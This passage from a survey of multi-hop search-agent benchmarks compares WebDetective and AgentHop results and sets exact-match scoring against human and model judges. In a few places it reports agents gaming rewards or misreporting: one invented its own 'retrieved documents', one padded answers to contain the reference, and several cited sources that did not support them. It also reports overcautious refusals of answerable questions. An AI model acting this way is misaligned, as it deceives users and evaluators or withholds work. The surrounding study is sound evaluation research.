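The definition of sufficient knowledge makes that conclusion less certain. The prompt "Kane Cornes has brother ___" gives the model the hint to consider a brother, which the question was designed to withhold. An agent that never considered Kane's brother still gets credit for the fact if it can fill in the blank. Some of the 70 failures may therefore be failures to discover the path rather than to combine facts the agent already had.

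o3-Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from questions for which it had insufficient knowledge. It answered 29 of these correctly, compared with 13 for GPT-5. It may have known some of the answers directly, since only Qwen3-235B had to fail the questions from memory.

### Refusing when evidence is missing

An agent that has not found the evidence can say so instead of guessing. GPT-5 did this on only 2 of the 42 questions where it lacked sufficient knowledge, and Grok-4 did it on 19 of its 52.

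GPT-5 and Grok-4 both have 50.5% accuracy, but GPT-5 gave 96 wrong answers and Grok-4 only 50. A user who can't check the answers would be better off with Grok-4, but an accuracy table would not show this. Grok-4 was sometimes too cautious, though, and refused 30 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge.

WebDetective scores refusals with another F1. Recall is the share of questions with insufficient knowledge that the agent refused, and precision is the share of refusals made on such questions. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the highest score, 54%, but it refused 124 of the 200 questions and answered only 27 correctly. Its high score doesn't show good judgement, because every question has an answer somewhere in the collection, so an agent with tool calls left should usually keep searching.

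Song and colleagues also average the refusal and knowledge-use scores and multiply the result by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge. GPT-5 gets 23% on this combined measure, and they cite the gap between 79% and 23% as evidence that combining facts is a bottleneck. But the measure heavily penalizes an agent for not refusing. GPT-5 would have scored only 35% if it had never refused but had correctly answered all 158 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge. Comparing 158 with 88 is a fairer way to measure how much knowledge went unused.

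### Forgotten knowledge and misleading context

To find out why an agent fails despite having sufficient knowledge, the researchers ask the model the question again and give it only the pages from the intended chain that it had opened. If it still fails, they call this forgetting, because it did not supply the missing facts from memory even though it could fill in the blanks. If it succeeds, they conclude that irrelevant pages and failed searches had misled it in the original run.

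GPT-5's rates were 17.7% for forgetting and 32.9% for being led astray. The paper defines both as shares of the failures, but the percentages match 28 and 52 of all 158 questions for which GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge. If so, 52 of GPT-5's 70 failures disappeared when it was given only the relevant pages. That leaves 18 failures, fewer than the 28 cases of forgetting, so the forgetting count probably includes some questions that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly.

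Forgetting was about 10 points more common than being led astray on average across all the models, and Song and colleagues called it the dominant problem. A few weak models account for much of that difference. The median difference is 4 points, and being led astray was more common for GPT-5, o3-Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

"Forgetting" is also an imprecise name. If an agent opened every page in the chain and fails again when given those pages, it has misread the text or missed the inference rather than forgotten anything. Being led astray is ambiguous too, because removing the irrelevant pages both shortens the text and shows the model which pages matter. GPT-5 may have succeeded the second time because the test revealed part of the path.

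### Does hiding names resemble real search?

People ask questions without explaining how to find the answer, so in this respect WebDetective is more realistic than HotpotQA or MuSiQue. Someone who wants to know who Kane Cornes's father is will ask that directly, without mentioning his brother's stepmother.

But nobody would normally need three steps to find this out. In a real encyclopedia, a page about a sportsman either names his father or probably doesn't cover his family, and if the name is missing, searching for it usually works better than opening his brother's page. An agent that finds no father on Kane's page, then searches for one without success, can reasonably suspect that the collection lacks the answer. Song and colleagues describe agents that learned about Chad, declined to open his page and declared further search useless. They count this as giving up too early, and under WebDetective's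 rules it is. They also noted that agents could not distinguish a hidden fact from one they had not yet looked for.

The setting better resembles searches where nobody has written down the answer directly, as in some historical or investigative work, and a researcher has to guess which relationship might lead to it. WebDetective may be a reasonable test of that ability, though its scores are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail on ordinary questions.

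The claim that agents can follow a path but not discover one also lacks a control, because the experiments cover only questions without hints. Testing the same models on questions with hints, like the one about the stepmother's husband, in the same masked collection would show how many points they lose when the hints are missing.

### One target paper or two

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer-science papers and the citations between them, and it hides nothing from the agent. The agent starts with one paper, a question and four options. It can look up abstracts, list a paper's references or section headings, search by keyword, and read a section in full. Reading a section uses 5 points from a budget of 30, and each other lookup uses 1. A run also ends after 20 turns or 200,000 tokens.

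The targets are the papers that contain the answer. There are 568 questions with one target and 443 with two. A target can be one or two citations away from the starting paper. If it is two away, the agent has to go through a paper in between, which makes the search longer. When a question has two targets, the agent has to combine facts from both papers.

For the three models with published results by question type, a second citation step lowered accuracy at least as much as a second target did. Moving a single target from one citation away to two lowered accuracy by 16 points for GPT-5.3 codex, 20 for DeepSeek-chat and 16 for Gemma-4-31B. Adding a second target one citation away lowered it by 9, 17 and 0 points, respectively. Only 90 questions have a single target one citation away, so the differences are approximate.

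In one question, the starting paper is *Reflexion*, about agents that learn from written feedback. The question asks how two earlier systems, WebGPT and SayCan, worked and how well they did. WebGPT answers questions by browsing, and SayCan plans actions for a robot. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the references, read two sections of the WebGPT paper and the experimental results of the SayCan paper, and answered correctly, using 19 points in total. Kimi-K2.5 used 10 points to read *Reflexion*. It then read the same two WebGPT sections and had 3 points left when it tried to open the SayCan paper. The program rejected the request, and Kimi chose a wrong option.

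### Recall and conversion

AgentHop divides each model's performance into two rates:

- recall = P(the agent read at least one section of every target paper)
- conversion = P(right answer | the agent read at least one section of every target paper)

By this definition, Kimi failed on recall because it never read the SayCan paper. The paper that presents this example describes Kimi as having succeeded on recall, which appears to be a mistake.

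The table gives results for 8 of the 19 models, in percent. In the closed-book runs, the models still saw the four options.

| Model | Recall, one target | Recall, two | Conversion, one target | Conversion, two | Accuracy | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 86.8 | 75.2 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 89.1 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 81.2 | 62.3 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 82.5 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 55.2 |
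| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 93.6 | 89.1 | 76.6 | 48.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.1 | 52.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 | 64.8 | 31.7 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 72.4 | 50.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.4 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 14.5 |

All 19 models had lower recall with two targets than with one, which would be expected even if each paper were just as easy to find. If Gemini-3 Pro found each target independently 86.8% of the time, it would find both in 75.3% of cases, and it found both in 75.2%. The match is partly luck, because most single targets are two citations away, while most pairs are only one citation away.

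Conversion depends much more on the model. Gemini-3 Pro did as well with two papers as with one, so there is no sign that combining them was harder for it. With two papers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 17 points and Kimi-K2.5 lost 11. Gemma-4-31B gained 7, but its overall conversion ranged from 69% to 80% across three runs of the full test, so the gain may be run-to-run variation.

Two models can have similar accuracy for different reasons. The two Claude models are within a point of each other overall, but Opus found the target papers more often and Sonnet made better use of the ones it found. Opus had read all the target papers in about half of the questions it got wrong, compared with about a quarter for Sonnet.

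Some conversion failures are failures to find evidence. An agent gets credit for recall after reading any section of a target paper, even one that doesn't contain the answer. Across all models, 14% of the runs with recall never reached a section that the researchers marked as stating the evidence. Those runs had a conversion rate of 49%, compared with 74% to 78% in the others, and account for about a quarter of all conversion failures. Running out of resources also lowers conversion. Gemini-3 Flash gave no answer in 31% of its runs, nearly always because it reached the token limit, and each of those runs counts as wrong.

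### When the models stop

Park and colleagues also recorded what each model did after it read the last target paper it needed. They found that models from the same company mostly showed similar stopping behavior.

The OpenAI models tended to answer immediately. GPT-5.3 codex did so in 47% of single-target runs and 66% of two-target runs. This was sometimes too early. In 53% of the two-target runs where GPT-5.4 missed at least one paper, it stopped searching after finding one.

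The Claude models almost never answered at once. In about two-thirds of runs they first used a tool for writing down their thoughts, and GLM-5.1 often did the same. The DeepSeek models, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini-3 Flash kept reading in 77% to 93% of single-target runs. Gemini-3 Pro answered at once in 36% of these runs and read more in 49%. Models from the same company tended to behave alike, except for the two Gemini models.

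Runs in which a model wrote down its thoughts after reading tended to be more accurate, but this isn't enough to conclude that checking before answering is better. GPT-5.3 codex rarely used the thinking tool before answering, yet it was more accurate overall than either Claude model. It also reasons internally before each action, so it may have checked its answer without using the tool. Reading on after the last target is not necessarily a mistake, since the agent isn't told how many targets there are.

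### What four options give away

AgentHop uses multiple-choice questions, which avoid the problems of exact match because the scoring program only has to compare a letter. However, an agent can also answer correctly without finding any evidence. The 25% expected from random guessing is a poor baseline here, because closed-book accuracy ranged from 8% for Gemma-3-27B to 73% for Gemini-3 Pro.

Ten of the 19 models did worse than chance, probably because of how Park and colleagues produced the wrong options. They had GPT-5.4 answer each question from the starting paper alone, from a related but wrong paper, and from memory. A model without access to the papers will often pick one of those answers because it seems more plausible than the correct one.

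The six leading commercial models averaged 54% on questions about the most cited quarter of papers and 58% on the least cited quarter. If Gemini-3 Pro's high closed-book score came from remembering the papers, strong models should have done better on the famous ones. The models may instead have recognized which option best fits the question. In the *Reflexion* example, one option describes the results of *Reflexion* and another is about toxicity and mathematics, so neither answers the question about WebGPT and SayCan.

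This affects how much we can infer from conversion. Gemini-3 Pro answered about 57% of the questions correctly even when it had not read all the target papers. Its 97% conversion with two targets must therefore include questions it would have got right anyway. The gain from tools is easier to interpret. It was 16 points for Gemini-3 Pro, 34 for GPT-5.3 codex and 32 for Kimi-K2.5. Three models, including Gemini-3 Flash, did worse with tools than without.

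A multiple-choice question can also have a doubtful reference answer. The option Kimi chose in the *Reflexion* example describes both systems accurately and gives the same success rates as the correct option, 56% for WebGPT and 74% for SayCan. It is wrong mainly because it leaves out some details.

### Is finding or combining the limit?

Results on the two benchmarks seem to conflict over whether agents struggle more with finding evidence or with using it. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 71% of the WebDetective questions it failed, which suggests that its main problem was using evidence. On AgentHop, Gemini-3 Pro had read all the target papers for only 28% of the questions it got wrong, which suggests that its main problem was finding them.

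The studies differ in their models, their tasks and what they count as "found". WebDetective counts facts that the model could recall if asked. AgentHop requires the agent to read part of the paper. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts evidence as found once a document sufficient for the answer appears in the search results. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, five of the six agents tested had found no such document in 52% to 64% of their errors. An agent that answers from search snippets without opening a passage, as Roh and Han observed, would fail at using evidence under Liu, Zhu and colleagues' definition but at finding it under AgentHop's.

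Neither benchmark can show how often combining facts is too hard for a model, because both filtered out such questions. WebDetective kept a question only if Qwen3-235B could answer it from the complete evidence. Park and colleagues dropped 434 of AgentHop's candidate questions, about a quarter, because three models given the relevant papers did not agree on the intended answer. Many of those questions were probably faulty, but some may have been sound and difficult.

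On the questions that remain, the strongest agents rarely fail to combine papers they have read. Weaker agents such as MiniMax-M2.7 do fail in this way, so better searching alone would not be enough for them. GPT-5's failures on WebDetective are consistent with this if many of them came from failing to identify which facts mattered, since most disappeared when it received only the relevant pages.

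*Beyond Retrieval Failure* divides evidence that was not found into passages that no query could have returned and passages that the agent never asked for. In WebDetective, the agent can always reach the evidence through the previous page, and in AgentHop it can always reach it within two citations. When the agent misses something, it has usually looked in the wrong place, used its budget badly or stopped too soon, and the search engine is seldom the cause.

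## The same answers marked by exact match, people and model judges

Asking whether an agent missed a fact or misused it makes sense only if its answer was really wrong. Most scores for search agents come from exact match (EM), which rejects some correct answers because their wording differs from the reference answer. On AgenticRAGTracer's two-hop sequential questions, GPT-5 scored 48.4% by EM and 70.0% by GPT-4o-mini, the model judge that You and colleagues used. The difference is 85 questions, 42% of those that EM marked wrong.

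### Right answers rejected, unsound ones accepted

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked answers to Natural Questions by hand and found 493 correct answers that exact match (EM) had marked wrong. Many of these used another name for the same thing. EM does not match "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" with "B. R. Ambedkar", and it rejects "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing because the reference is "Peking". EM also rejects correct answers with extra words, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the reference is "1995".

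Answers can also differ from the reference in precision, as "about 3.99 degrees" does from "3.97 degrees". The marker has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a more detailed answer is not always better. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) marks HotpotQA answers with a model judge whose instructions include a question about which country Maharashtra Metro Rail is in. The reference is "India", and the judge has to reject "Maharashtra" because, although the location is correct, it is a state and not a country.

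Some reference answers are out of date. One question in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample asks for the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. Natural Questions came out in 2019 and the programme ran until 2021, so a correct answer today would not match the reference.

The opposite error, accepting a wrong answer, gets less attention. *Inside-Out* (2025) gives EM a precision of 100% "by definition", meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. That holds only if the references are right, because EM also accepts answers that match a wrong reference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200 questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and discarded 39 because the reference was wrong.

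EM also accepts lucky guesses, answers reached by shortcuts, and answers that rest on invented evidence. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that during training its search agent sometimes wrote its own "retrieved documents" without having searched, which a score based only on the final answer would not reveal.

### Marking by hand

Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 random questions from Natural Questions and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers marked every answer without knowing which system it came from or whether it was the reference answer. They could check facts with a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (14%), and a third person settled those.

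The table gives the results, in percent, for five of the systems. InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, answered from memory, while the other three systems read passages from Wikipedia. InstructGPT was also the model judge.

| System | EM | Token F1 | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
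| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

The two versions of InstructGPT ranked last by exact match (EM), but the version with examples ranked first when people marked the answers. Its lead over EMDR² is uncertain because the margin of error is about 5 points. Its 17-point lead over DPR is well outside that margin, although it was 12 points behind DPR by EM.

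The 64 examples were training questions with their reference answers. They raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its score from human judges by only 4. The model mostly learned from them how answers in Natural Questions are worded.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares string matching with human marks for five systems on two single-hop datasets. On Natural Questions, the human marks were 5 to 20 points higher and changed the ranking, moving GPT-3.5 from last place to third and GPT-4 above Bing Chat. On TriviaQA, they were at most 5 points higher and the ranking stayed the same. TriviaQA comes with long lists of alternative names for its answers, which probably explains much of the difference between the datasets.

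Ho and Huang's team repeated the exercise with eight newer models, marking by hand 1,288 answers to the 161 questions they had kept. Exact match (EM) had a correlation of 0.22 with the human marks, compared with 0.40 for token F1 (counting any F1 above 0.5 as correct) and 0.85 for the best of three model judges. The EM figure probably understates how well EM agrees with people in ordinary use. None of Llama 3.1 70B's 161 answers exactly matched the reference, although its EM scores on larger samples from two of the datasets were 61% and 34%. The questions marked by hand must therefore have included unusually many on which EM fails.

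The larger samples, which a model judge marked, show how much a score can depend on wording. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by EM and Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4%. When the judge re-marked the answers that EM had rejected, the scores rose to 84.6% and 88.7%. Both models were given the text and answered about equally well, but Mixtral seldom gave an answer without extra words.

### AgenticRAGTracer marked twice

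AgenticRAGTracer's two sets of scores allow a similar comparison for search agents. The table covers two-hop questions, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Comparison: EM | F1 | Judge | Sequential: EM | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 41.7 | 51.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.8 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 37.7 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| o4-mini | 77.7 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 47.8 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
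| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 48.4 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
| Search-R1 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 65.4 | 25.5 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 | 65.1 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 32.8 | 35.1 |

On the 471 comparison questions, Qwen2.5-72B scores highest by EM, followed by o4-mini and then GPT-5. The judge's scores give the reverse order. Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so neither order is certain. The gap between the two methods is clearly largest for GPT-5, where the judge accepted 56 more answers than EM, compared with 39 more for o4-mini and 26 more for Qwen2.5-72B. By token F1, the three models are within half a point of each other.

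### Learning to please the marker

Search-R1 was trained from Qwen2.5-7B with an exact-match reward. On the two-hop comparison questions, it scored 12 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B by exact match but 5 points lower by the judge's marks.

The same thing happens over the whole benchmark. Across all six groups of questions, 513 of Search-R1's 1,305 answers are correct by EM, compared with 426 of the starting model's. The judge accepts 574 and 581. Training therefore raised the EM score by nearly 7 points without raising the judge's score, so much of the gain must have been in the format of the answers, as with InstructGPT's 64 examples.

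Search-R1 may still have learned something about searching. It was trained with a different agent program from the one in this test, so some of its training may not have carried over. The judge may also have been too strict. On the 64 four-hop comparison questions, EM marked ten of Search-R1's answers correct and the judge only eight. If both graded the same answers, the judge rejected at least two that matched the reference exactly.

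A reward can also be too strict to learn from. Song and colleagues trained the R1-Searcher agent three times from the same 7B model, using a different reward each time: EM, token F1, or whether the agent's answer contained the reference answer. The first three columns of figures give EM scores, and the last gives the average share of answers containing the reference answer.

| Reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Bamboogle | Contains the reference, average |
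|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 39.7 |
| Contains the reference | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 59.5 |
| Token F1 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 60.6 |

The agent trained on EM did worst on two of the three datasets, even when scored by EM. Song and colleagues blamed EM's strictness. A nearly correct answer gets the same reward as a completely wrong one, so the agent gets no sign that it is getting closer.

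One unlucky run could explain the result just as well. On HotpotQA, the three agents were within 5 points of each other, and Search-R1 learned to search from an EM reward without a similar collapse. Song and colleagues would have needed to repeat the training to tell the two explanations apart.

The agent that was rewarded when its answer contained the reference answer often exploited this by writing long answers that included the right one among irrelevant material.

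### Does EM distort the gap between the two kinds of question?

If exact match lowered single-hop and multi-hop scores by the same number of points, it would make agents look worse without changing the gap between the two. Results from Qian and colleagues suggest this can happen. For 11 of their PL-Search agents, accepting any answer that contained the reference answer raised the mean single-hop score by an average of 4.1 points and the mean multi-hop score by 3.9. For the 7B base agent, the gap between the two means was 14.0 points by exact match and 13.7 by the looser rule.

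But those agents had all learned to give short answers, and the looser rule only allows extra words. It still marks "Jicheng" wrong when the reference answer is "Peking". Human markers and model judges accept more answers, and the number of points this adds varies widely.

*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) gives further figures for two multi-hop datasets. Its agent keeps the documents it finds in named sets, which it can then combine or count. The agent uses GPT-4.1 without further training, so it has not been tuned to the datasets' answer style. The table shows its results beside two earlier sets of figures.

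| Dataset | Kind | System | String match (%) | People or judge (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | single-hop | mean of five 2023 systems | 59.0 | 72.3 (people) | 13 |
| TriviaQA | single-hop | mean of five 2023 systems | 77.0 | 79.1 (people) | 2 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | plain RAG in the ReSearch experiments | 31.9 | 49.6 (judge) | 18 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | multi-hop | plain RAG in the ReSearch experiments | 25.8 | 29.5 (judge) | 4 |
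| 2WikiMultihopQA | multi-hop | ScalableRAG | 59.7 | 86.8 (judge) | 27 |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | ScalableRAG | 33.7 | 58.9 (judge) | 25 |

The difference varies as much within each kind of question as between the two kinds. With errors of the size in the first four rows, string matching would overstate the gap between TriviaQA and HotpotQA by about 16 points and understate the gap between Natural Questions and 2WikiMultihopQA by about 9 points.

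Correcting each dataset's scores by a fixed amount would not help either, because the two systems tested on 2WikiMultihopQA lost 4 and 27 points. EM can reject more right answers from a stronger system because it gives more of them, and untrained systems word their answers more freely.

The gap between exact match and the judge seems to depend more on the type of answer than on the number of hops. On AgenticRAGTracer's sequential questions, GPT-5's total was 31% lower under exact match than under the judge at two hops, 21% lower at three and 42% lower at four. The pattern was the same for o4-mini (28%, 15% and 38%) and Grok-4 (32%, 16% and 35%). If longer chains made answers harder to match, the gap would be larger at three hops than at two. The three-hop questions probably happen to have answers that can be written in fewer ways.

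Comparing two systems on the same questions removes differences in answer type, but the systems may still answer in different styles. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ScalableRAG and an earlier system, HippoRAG2, score almost the same by EM (59.7% and 58.5%), but they score 86.8% and 74.0% by the judge. EM alone would have hidden this 13-point difference, which is far too large to be chance because each figure comes from 1,000 questions.

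### How far to trust a model judge

To find out how well model judges work, researchers compare their marks with people's. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of answers on which two markers agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

People do not agree perfectly with one another either. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three people marked each of 1,994 answers, including 342 to HotpotQA questions, as right, partly right or wrong. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of the 54 models that marked the same answers reached 0.813, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

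GPT-4o-mini, the judge for AgenticRAGTracer and R1-Searcher, did less well, ranking 34th of the 54. Its marks had a correlation of 0.804 with people's average mark. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, came first with 0.880. The chat version of GPT-5 was only one place above GPT-4o-mini, so a model that is good at answering questions isn't necessarily good at marking answers.

Han and colleagues also warned against relying on correlation. A judge that always marks too low can correlate almost perfectly with people while rarely giving the same mark. The correlations in Ho and Huang's study therefore don't show how lenient the judges were.

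*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests obscure knowledge, used a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three graduate students also marked the answers of four leading models. The judge agreed with them on 90% to 93% of answers and ranked the models in the same order. Its scores were only 1.4 points higher on average, because most of its errors cancelled out. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but up to one mark in ten may be doubtful, which is a problem for someone collecting an agent's failures to find out what went wrong.

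High accuracy is weak evidence that a judge is reliable when nearly all the answers it marks are obviously wrong. *Inside-Out* reports that its judge was more than 99% accurate. On questions about who is married to whom, the judge marked 314,880 answers sampled from models and rejected 311,324 of them, so a program that rejected every answer would have agreed with it 98.9% of the time. More usefully, the results show that exact match would have missed about four-fifths of the 3,556 answers the judge accepted, since only 669 of them were exact matches.

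You and colleagues checked their judge on 20 answers from each subset and found near-perfect agreement with people and with two stronger models. Perfect agreement on 20 answers could still occur with an error rate of up to 14% in that subset. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* relies on a 2024 study that found 98% agreement between people and a model judge. It uses that study's instructions with GPT-5-mini, which did not exist in 2024.

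A model judge's agreement with people on one task also may not carry over to another. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human marker in 84 of 100 cases when judging whether a model had declined to answer. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labelled the response a refusal and the person did not. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) used a model judge to sort multi-hop errors by type. The judge's agreement with people exceeded 90% on simpler datasets such as 2WikiMultihopQA, but varied with the dataset and the model under test.

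### Where judges go wrong

Model judges can mark long, confident answers as correct when they are wrong. InstructGPT without examples tended to write several sentences and add unrequested details. Of the 86 answers that Kamalloo and colleagues marked wrong, 47 contained claims they could not trace to any source. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of those 47, which is why it ranked the version without examples first. GPT-4, a better judge, accepted only 9.

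One of the wrong answers is debatable. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson and gave plenty of detail. Kamalloo and colleagues counted this as an error because he won in 1976, but he won for a film released in 1975. The question could refer to the year of the award or the year of the film, so a more careful judge would not settle whether the answer is correct.

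Answers that list several items are also hard to mark. Ho and Huang's team asked which profession the film-makers Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared. The reference answer was "actor", and a model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human marker rejected this, but the model judge accepted it. The judge's marks had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's marks on questions about jobs, compared with 0.90 on questions about numbers. Many people have several jobs, so the marker has to decide how many extra or missing jobs to allow.

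Judges are not always too generous. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026), which asks single-hop and multi-hop questions about French newspapers and parliamentary debates, reports that a strong judge was highly reliable when it marked an answer correct. Marking depends heavily on how the instructions treat partly correct answers. One version let the judge mark answers as partly correct, and another required it to choose between correct and incorrect.

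A judge might also favour its own answers. Ho and Huang's team looked for cases where a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. These made up 5.8% of the answers that EM had rejected for Llama 3.1 8B, but less than 1% for three other models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the GPT-5.6 Sol judge scored its own answers 2.0 points higher than people did, and those of the other three models 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. Any favouritism in that test therefore added about a point at most, probably because the judge could see the reference answer.

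Hasson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each mark every answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the two models' scores were within about one point of each other for every system except GraphRAG, which organizes documents into a network before searching. GPT-4.1 gave GraphRAG 35.6%, while Gemini gave it 19.0%.

GraphRAG's exact-match score on the same questions was 30.0%. If all three figures refer to the same answers, Gemini must have marked at least 110 answers wrong that were identical to the reference. No competent judge would do that, so a fault in the marking program seems more likely.

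### Looser rules without a judge

Token F1 is a modest improvement on EM. Kamalloo and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the 12 systems with people's ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order. EM scored 0.23, F1 0.37 and the InstructGPT judge 0.75. Tang, Ng and Tung's looser rule for HotpotQA counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above a threshold. How well such a rule agrees with people depends heavily on the threshold. In Ho and Huang's study, the correlation with people's judgements fell from 0.45 to 0.24 as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.8.

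F1 can also overstate an agent's accuracy because it gives credit for shared words. On AgenticRAGTracer's four-hop comparison questions, Search-R1 scored 25.7 on F1, but EM marked only 15.6% of its answers correct and the judge only 12.5%.

Accepting any answer that contains the reference allows for extra words, but it also rewards an agent for listing every possibility. An agent that names both options in a comparison question will always pass. Song and colleagues' results on 2WikiMultihopQA, where many questions offer two options, show how misleading this test can be. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, IRCoT passed on 49.2% of questions and a method called Self-Ask on 33.6%, but the model judge gave IRCoT 11.4% and Self-Ask 47.8%. The judge may have rejected some correct IRCoT answers because they rambled, but IRCoT is unlikely to have been more accurate than Self-Ask.

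Researchers can instead add more accepted answers to each question. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer that people had approved, and researchers can now use the longer lists to mark new systems by plain string matching. They also tested an old dataset, CuratedTREC, whose reference answers are patterns that allow varied wording. The patterns were still too strict, but they ranked most systems much as people did. Both lists and patterns take work to write, and a new model may still phrase a correct answer in a way they don't cover.

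A compromise that leaves fewer answers to judge is to mark by EM first and send a judge only the answers that fail. Ho and Huang's team found that this gave nearly the same scores as judging every answer. It also prevents a judge from rejecting an exact match, so Search-R1's score on the four-hop comparison questions could not have fallen below its EM score.

### What EM is still good for

EM costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. Anyone can check a score from 2018 by running the same few lines of code on the same answers. Kamalloo and colleagues' InstructGPT judgements are harder to repeat because OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of the model they used.

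Persuasive wording doesn't raise an EM score either. This matters most in training, where an agent tries thousands of answers and repeats whatever earns a reward. An agent trained with a judge like InstructGPT could learn that long, confident answers often pass. With EM, it can at worst learn to imitate the wording of the reference answers, which keeps its own answers short.

EM is also reasonably fair for comparing systems that write answers in the same style. When researchers train two versions of one agent with the same reward and test them on the same questions, EM should reject about the same share of correct answers from each. It is much less suitable for comparing a trained agent with an untrained one, or with a model from another company. In those cases, a second score from a judge shows whether the difference remains under another marking method.

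### Checking the evidence as well

Even a perfect judge of answers would miss an agent that reached the right answer without support. Qian and colleagues asked an agent who sings "All I Can Think About Is Getting You Home", and its search returned passages about songs with similar names. The agent wrote that, according to these documents, the singer was Guy Sebastian, but none of them mentioned him. Exact match marked the answer wrong because the reference answer is Chris Young, but it would have accepted an invented name that happened to be right.

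Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to measure how often this happens. They told it to ignore whether the answer was correct and decide only whether the reasoning depended on facts in the retrieved text. The reasoning lacked support in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1, 13.4% for an agent called IKEA, 11.1% for AutoRefine and about 4% for their own agent, SOAR.

Some of SOAR's advantage may come from its reward for naming its sources. It may rely on memory nearly as often as the others but report this more often. That would still help readers decide which claims to check.

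Because the judge ignored correctness, these rates don't show how many right answers lacked support. The 3B version of Search-R1 in these experiments averaged 37% by EM. The share of its answers that were both correct and supported could be anywhere from about 21%, if every unsupported case ended in a right answer, to 37%, if every unsupported case ended in a wrong one. Researchers could find the actual share by recording both marks for each question.

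## BrowseComp: hard searches with short answers

The standard datasets are becoming too easy for the leading agents. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) reported that recent systems were nearly perfect on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Exact-match scores are still much lower, such as GRASP's 63% on HotpotQA, but probably partly because of strict marking and faulty reference answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that HotpotQA also draws its evidence from Wikipedia, which language models have read during training.

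OpenAI has since published two harder tests. SimpleQA (2024) has questions about single facts, and BrowseComp (2025) has questions whose answers take a long search to find. The answers in both are short, and a model grades them.

### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question names its subject, so one page should be enough to answer it. It is difficult because the fact is obscure. Writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and the researchers dropped it if that answer disagreed with the writer's.

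About 3% of the questions are still faulty. When a third person answered 1,000 of them, the researchers traced 28 of the mismatches to errors in the questions. One question had two correct answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

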